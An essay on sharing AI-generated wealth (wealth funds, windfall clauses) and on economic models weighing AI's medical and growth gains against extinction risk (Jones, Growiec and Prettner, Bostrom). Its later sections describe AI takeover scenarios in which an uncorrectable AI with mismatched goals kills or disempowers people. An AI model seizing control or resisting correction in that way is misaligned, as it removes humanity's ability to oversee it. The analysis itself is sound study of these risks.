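To pay every American the $1,000 that Alaskans received in 2025, the OpenAI Foundation would need $340 billion a year. It owns 26 per cent of OpenAI's shares, so OpenAI would have to distribute $1.3 trillion a year to its shareholders. To fund the same payment for everyone in the world, OpenAI would have to distribute about $31 trillion a year, a quarter of today's world output. The Foundation's stake could matter a great deal if OpenAI came to dominate the economy, but it would offer little protection if a rival did.

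A public fund that held shares in many companies would avoid that problem. Sam Altman suggested in 2021 that large American companies should hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value each year, to be distributed to all adults. After ten years the public would own about 22 per cent of those companies if nobody sold. In October 2025 Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among the policies worth considering if automation moved fast. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a share in the growth from AI, but it did not settle how to pay for the fund, which is the hard part. A fund that must buy shares at today's prices gains only if AI turns out to be worth more than investors already expect.

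The US government has begun to acquire shares for other reasons. In August 2025 it took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in return for grants, most of which it had already promised. It also puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At 7 per cent a year after inflation, that would grow to about $3,400 by the child's 18th birthday, enough to yield roughly $100 a year. That is far too little to replace wages, but because the account belongs to the child, a later Congress would find it harder to cancel than a yearly payment.

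### Who could make the owners pay

All these plans rely on somebody being able to enforce them when the sums become enormous. A Windfall Clause is a contract, so a court could in principle order a company to pay. But a company earning 5 per cent of world output could afford to fight for decades, or could shift its profits to a subsidiary that hadn't signed. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, each elected by their own state's voters, supervise the OpenAI Foundation. Members of the public generally can't sue a charity for neglecting its purpose, so they would have to rely on those two officials.

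The value of shares held abroad depends on foreign governments. In 2022 Norway told its fund to sell its Russian shares, but trading restrictions prevented the sale, and the fund wrote off most of their value. A small country that put its savings into American AI companies would get its dividends only as long as the US government allowed it, even if its own institutions were sound.

People could improve their chances by settling the terms early, while employers still need them and elections still change policy. Alaska's experience suggests writing the payment into the constitution, as well as the fund. Spreading ownership among individuals, pension funds, charities and several levels of government would also help, because a ruler would have to defeat all of them to take everything. Kulveit and colleagues worry about people depending on the state. Direct ownership reduces that dependence,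 though people who need cash might sell their shares to the rich.

Even a constitutional right depends on people to carry out the court's order. At present, a government that stopped paying its citizens would need police officers and soldiers to face the crowds, and many of them would have parents or children who had lost their income. Kulveit and colleagues regard the ability of police and soldiers to refuse orders as one of the main checks on any state. A country that automated its police and army before it had secured its citizens' income would give up that check when it was most likely to need it.

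## Weighing abundance against the risk of extinction

People benefit from a guaranteed income only if they live to receive it, and some would happily give up their vote for another 50 healthy years. Many optimists about AI expect its largest gains to come from medicine, while the most worried writers expect it to kill everyone. A few economists have tried to estimate how much risk of extinction the gains would justify.

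### Faster science and longer lives

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He envisioned millions of copies of a system that outperforms Nobel prizewinners in most fields and runs whole research projects, including the laboratory work.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Amodei infers that a large supply of talent could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. He doesn't expect a century of progress in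 a year, because cells take time to grow and experiments often have to be done in sequence.

Amodei thinks AI could reduce deaths from cancer by 95 per cent or more and double the human lifespan to 150. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year, but at that pace they would fall by 87 per cent in a century, and a 95 per cent fall would take almost 150 years. AI would therefore have to do more than speed up the existing trend. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, but mostly because fewer children died. Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing would require different methods.

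AI has already helped medical research. Google DeepMind's protein-prediction system, AlphaFold, won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2025, Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a drug it had developed with AI to treat a lung-scarring disease. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients, so the result needs confirming in a larger one.

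It can be hard to tell how much the AI contributed. In February 2025 Google announced that its AI "co-scientist" had taken two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria, a question that José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had studied for years. The AI's answer matched their unpublished finding, but the system had received an earlier paper of theirs that contained an important part of the answer. Who gets the credit makes no difference to patients, but Amodei's forecast requires AI to make discoveries of its own, and it would be much weaker if people had already done the hard part.

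### How much risk extra consumption can justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. To compare the two, he has to express the value of life in terms of consumption. Economists value an American life at about $10 million, based largely on the extra pay people want for dangerous jobs. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption.

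The answer then depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines, which economists measure by relative risk aversion. If relative risk aversion is 1 (logarithmic utility), each tenfold rise in consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people already are. If it is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and each doubling of consumption halves the remaining distance to it.

A simplified example shows how much this matters. Let extinction have a value of 0 and present life a value of 6, and let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's. Life is then worth 6 + ln *c* with logarithmic utility and 7 − 1/*c* with a risk aversion of 2. If success would make life worth *u*, the gamble is worth taking when the risk of extinction is below 1 − 6/*u*.

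| Rise in consumption | Life is worth (logarithmic) | Highest acceptable risk | Life is worth (risk aversion of 2) | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.7 | 10% | 6.5 | 8% |
| Tenfold | 8.3 | 28% | 6.9 | 13% |
| Millionfold | 19.8 | 70% | 7.0 | 14% |

With a risk aversion of 2, almost all the benefit of growth comes early. Once people are ten times richer, even unlimited consumption would justify at most a further 1.4 per cent risk of extinction. If a society could become ten times richer while people kept control of AI, it would therefore have little reason to give up that control for more growth.

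Jones gets lower limits on acceptable extinction risk with a risk aversion of 2 because he assumes that people would become 2 per cent richer each year even without AI. In his model, this assumption halves the highest acceptable risk in exchange for unlimited consumption, from 14 to 7 per cent. If AI instead raises growth to 10 per cent a year, the limit is 4.9 per cent, compared with 35 per cent when utility is almost logarithmic.

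In another version of the model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a fixed annual risk of extinction. A society should keep using AI as long as the growth rate divided by the risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, that ratio is 10, above today's value of 6. With logarithmic utility, the society should continue for 40 years, by which time people would be 55 times richer and would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, the ratio is 5 and the society should stop at once. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

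### How longer lives change the answer

Jones finds that people should accept a much higher risk of extinction if AI also improves their health. If AI halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, life expectancy in his model doubles from 100 to 200 years. With 10 per cent growth and a risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable extinction risk then rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent. The increase is large because extra consumption adds less to well-being as people get richer, while extra years of life don't lose value this way in the model.

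Giving future people more weight can make a society either more or less willing to risk extinction. When Jones does this without assuming any health gains, the highest extinction risk worth accepting for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction would destroy more of what matters. With health gains, it rises from 30 to 91 per cent, partly because he assumes that births continue at the same rate, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. But he still gets a limit of 50 per cent if the population eventually settles at twice its previous size. These results depend on adding up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, and somebody who cares only about people already alive has no reason to value a larger population.

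### Why alignment decides who gains

Growiec and Prettner divide possible futures by four questions: whether AI becomes able to do all the work; if so, whether it takes over the important decisions; and if it does, whether its goals match human flourishing and whether they continue to match as circumstances change. They call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct its goals or corrects them itself. In one of their illustrations, each answer has a 50% probability.

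| Outcome | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| More of the same | AI never becomes able to do all the work | 50% |
| Faster growth | AI can do all the work, but people stay in charge | 25% |
| Cornucopia | AI takes over, and its goals match ours and stay that way | 6.25% |
| Doom | AI takes over, and its goals never match ours or stop doing so | 18.75% |

After a takeover, nobody could correct the AI, and it could kill everyone without being hostile. An AI that valued most of what people consume but not breathable air would have no reason to preserve it. It might also count something deadly, such as an addictive drug, as a benefit because people enjoy it. Even a well-meaning AI might stop working after people had forgotten how to live without it.

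"Human flourishing" is also ambiguous. An AI that maximized total wellbeing might create a vast population whose lives were barely worth living. If it maximized average wellbeing, it might keep the population small by limiting births or killing people.

Growiec and Prettner calculate how much extinction risk a benevolent planner deciding for everyone would accept in exchange for AI. In their main case, risk aversion is 1.5, AI raises growth to 30 per cent a year, and wellbeing counts for 3 per cent less with each year of delay. The planner would reject AI if the risk of immediate extinction were above 0.28 per cent. If extinction were certain to come eventually, the planner would accept AI only if people had at least 196 years before then. If the risk kept rising with consumption, the planner would never accept AI. With logarithmic utility, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction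 rises to 45 per cent.

The planner's extreme caution comes largely from an assumption about the level of consumption at which life is worth nothing. The published limits imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, so for someone who spends $47,000 a year, life would be worth nothing at $1 a year. In the main case, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's paper. With Jones's figure and everything else unchanged, the limit would be about 16 per cent instead of 0.28 per cent. Growiec and Prettner are right that the answer depends on risk aversion, but their headline figure depends just as much on this assumption.

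### How much safety is worth

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk if nobody could stop AI. Even with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. This result is much less sensitive to the value of life, and with Jones's figure for that value, the planner would still give up 80 per cent. The result assumes an economy growing at 30 per cent a year, so people who began with an eighth of today's consumption would be back at today's level after seven years. Few voters would agree to such a sharp initial cut, even with that recovery.

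The planner would also give up at least 10 per cent of consumption to avoid much smaller risks, a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction and a 1 per cent chance of extinction 50 years later. The paper links these figures to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the overall risk below 0.01 per cent. But they apply only after an AI takeover, which is very unlikely in the paper's illustration of his view, so somebody who agreed with LeCun would have reason to give up far less.

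Willingness to pay measures what success would be worth, but spending trillions might achieve little if nobody knows how to align a very powerful AI. Still, the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, according to figures Growiec and Prettner cite. Spending has grown since then but remains far below 1 per cent of world consumption.

### Unknown odds and a single planner

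Estimates of the risk range from almost nothing to near certainty. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has put it at about 50 per cent, and the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from AI this century at about 10 per cent. There are no past AI takeovers to check these estimates against. If the highest acceptable risk is 0.28 per cent, nearly all of them are too high to justify going ahead. If it is 16 per cent, going ahead would be acceptable on Ord's estimate but not on Hinton's. The heads of several leading AI companies have given figures of around 10 to 25 per cent, some below that limit and some above it.

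A model with a single planner also leaves out disagreements between people. In the simplified illustration with a risk aversion of 2, somebody with half the average consumption would accept a risk of up to 26 per cent for a tenfold rise, while somebody with ten times the average would accept only 1.3 per cent. By this reasoning, the wealthy founders of AI companies should be among the most cautious people. They may accept more risk than this because they expect to gain power as well as money, or because they believe a rival will build the technology anyway. Growiec and Prettner warn that the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders and executives whose careers suggest unusually little fear of existential risk.

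*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that people who care only about their own survival have reason to accept more risk than would be best for humanity, because they don't count the loss of later generations if AI causes extinction. Better safety techniques might then encourage such people to deploy a dangerous AI sooner.

The planner also works with averages, so ownership of the automated economy matters here too. If nine people in ten gained nothing from the tenfold rise, the illustration's limit on acceptable extinction risk would fall from 13 to 1.6 per cent.

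### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI could save most of them, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by AI could keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. They would then live another 1,400 years on average. If *p* is the chance that the AI kills everyone at once, building it increases their life expectancy as long as (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *p* must be below about 97 per cent. If AI extended lifespans only to 150, as Amodei predicts, the limit would be about two-thirds.

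Hardly anyone would accept a 97 per cent chance of dying today for a 3 per cent chance of living to 1,400, even though the average is slightly better than 40 years. Bostrom recognizes this problem and also considers people who value distant years less. If each year is worth 3 per cent less than the one before, the highest acceptable risk of death in his simple comparison is about 44 per cent.

It is more useful to compare building AI now with building it later. Suppose a year's delay would reduce the risk of extinction from 10 to 9 per cent. It would save about 82 million people on average, more than the 62 million who would die during that year, even if AI could have saved them all immediately. If a further year reduced the risk by only half a percentage point, it would lose more lives than it saved. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, though it can be longer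 if the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses slowly. He often favours developing AI quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully, but warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

A pause can also make sense in Jones's framework. Houlden extended the model in *‘The AI Dilemma’* to include safety progress, and corrected an error in the code in August 2025. The corrected results include cases in which some delay is best.

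Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who are already alive and leaves future generations for later work. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic complained that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and that people would still quote it as a reason to speed up AI development. The reply was that ethics is complicated and it helps to study one part at a time. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but not of using it to set policy. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, so he has more to gain from quick medical progress than most people, yet in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

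### Survival without power, and AI successors

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment. In the latter, people lose any realistic way to regain influence over the future but may remain alive and prosperous. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate the probability of either outcome.

Growiec and Prettner include permanent disempowerment in their definition of doom. But people have no power in cornucopia either, and the planner still counts that as the best outcome. The calculation gives no value to having a say, whether people lose it gradually or in a sudden takeover. Suppose losing it took 1 point off the value of life in the simplified illustration. With a risk aversion of 2, life with ten times today's consumption would be worth 5.9, compared with 6 for present life. People should then refuse the takeover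 even if it carried no risk of extinction.

All these calculations also leave out the welfare of AIs. Some people, including the AI researcher Richard Sutton, think humanity should welcome AI successors. If AIs that replaced us had lives worth 3 on the same scale, extinction would be less bad, and the acceptable risk for a tenfold rise would go from 13 to 23 per cent. If their lives were miserable enough to count as −3, the acceptable risk would fall to 9 per cent. Abundance would also be worth less if the AIs producing it suffered. Nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI can feel anything, so the people deciding whether to take the risk may not know whether AI successors would have lives worth living.
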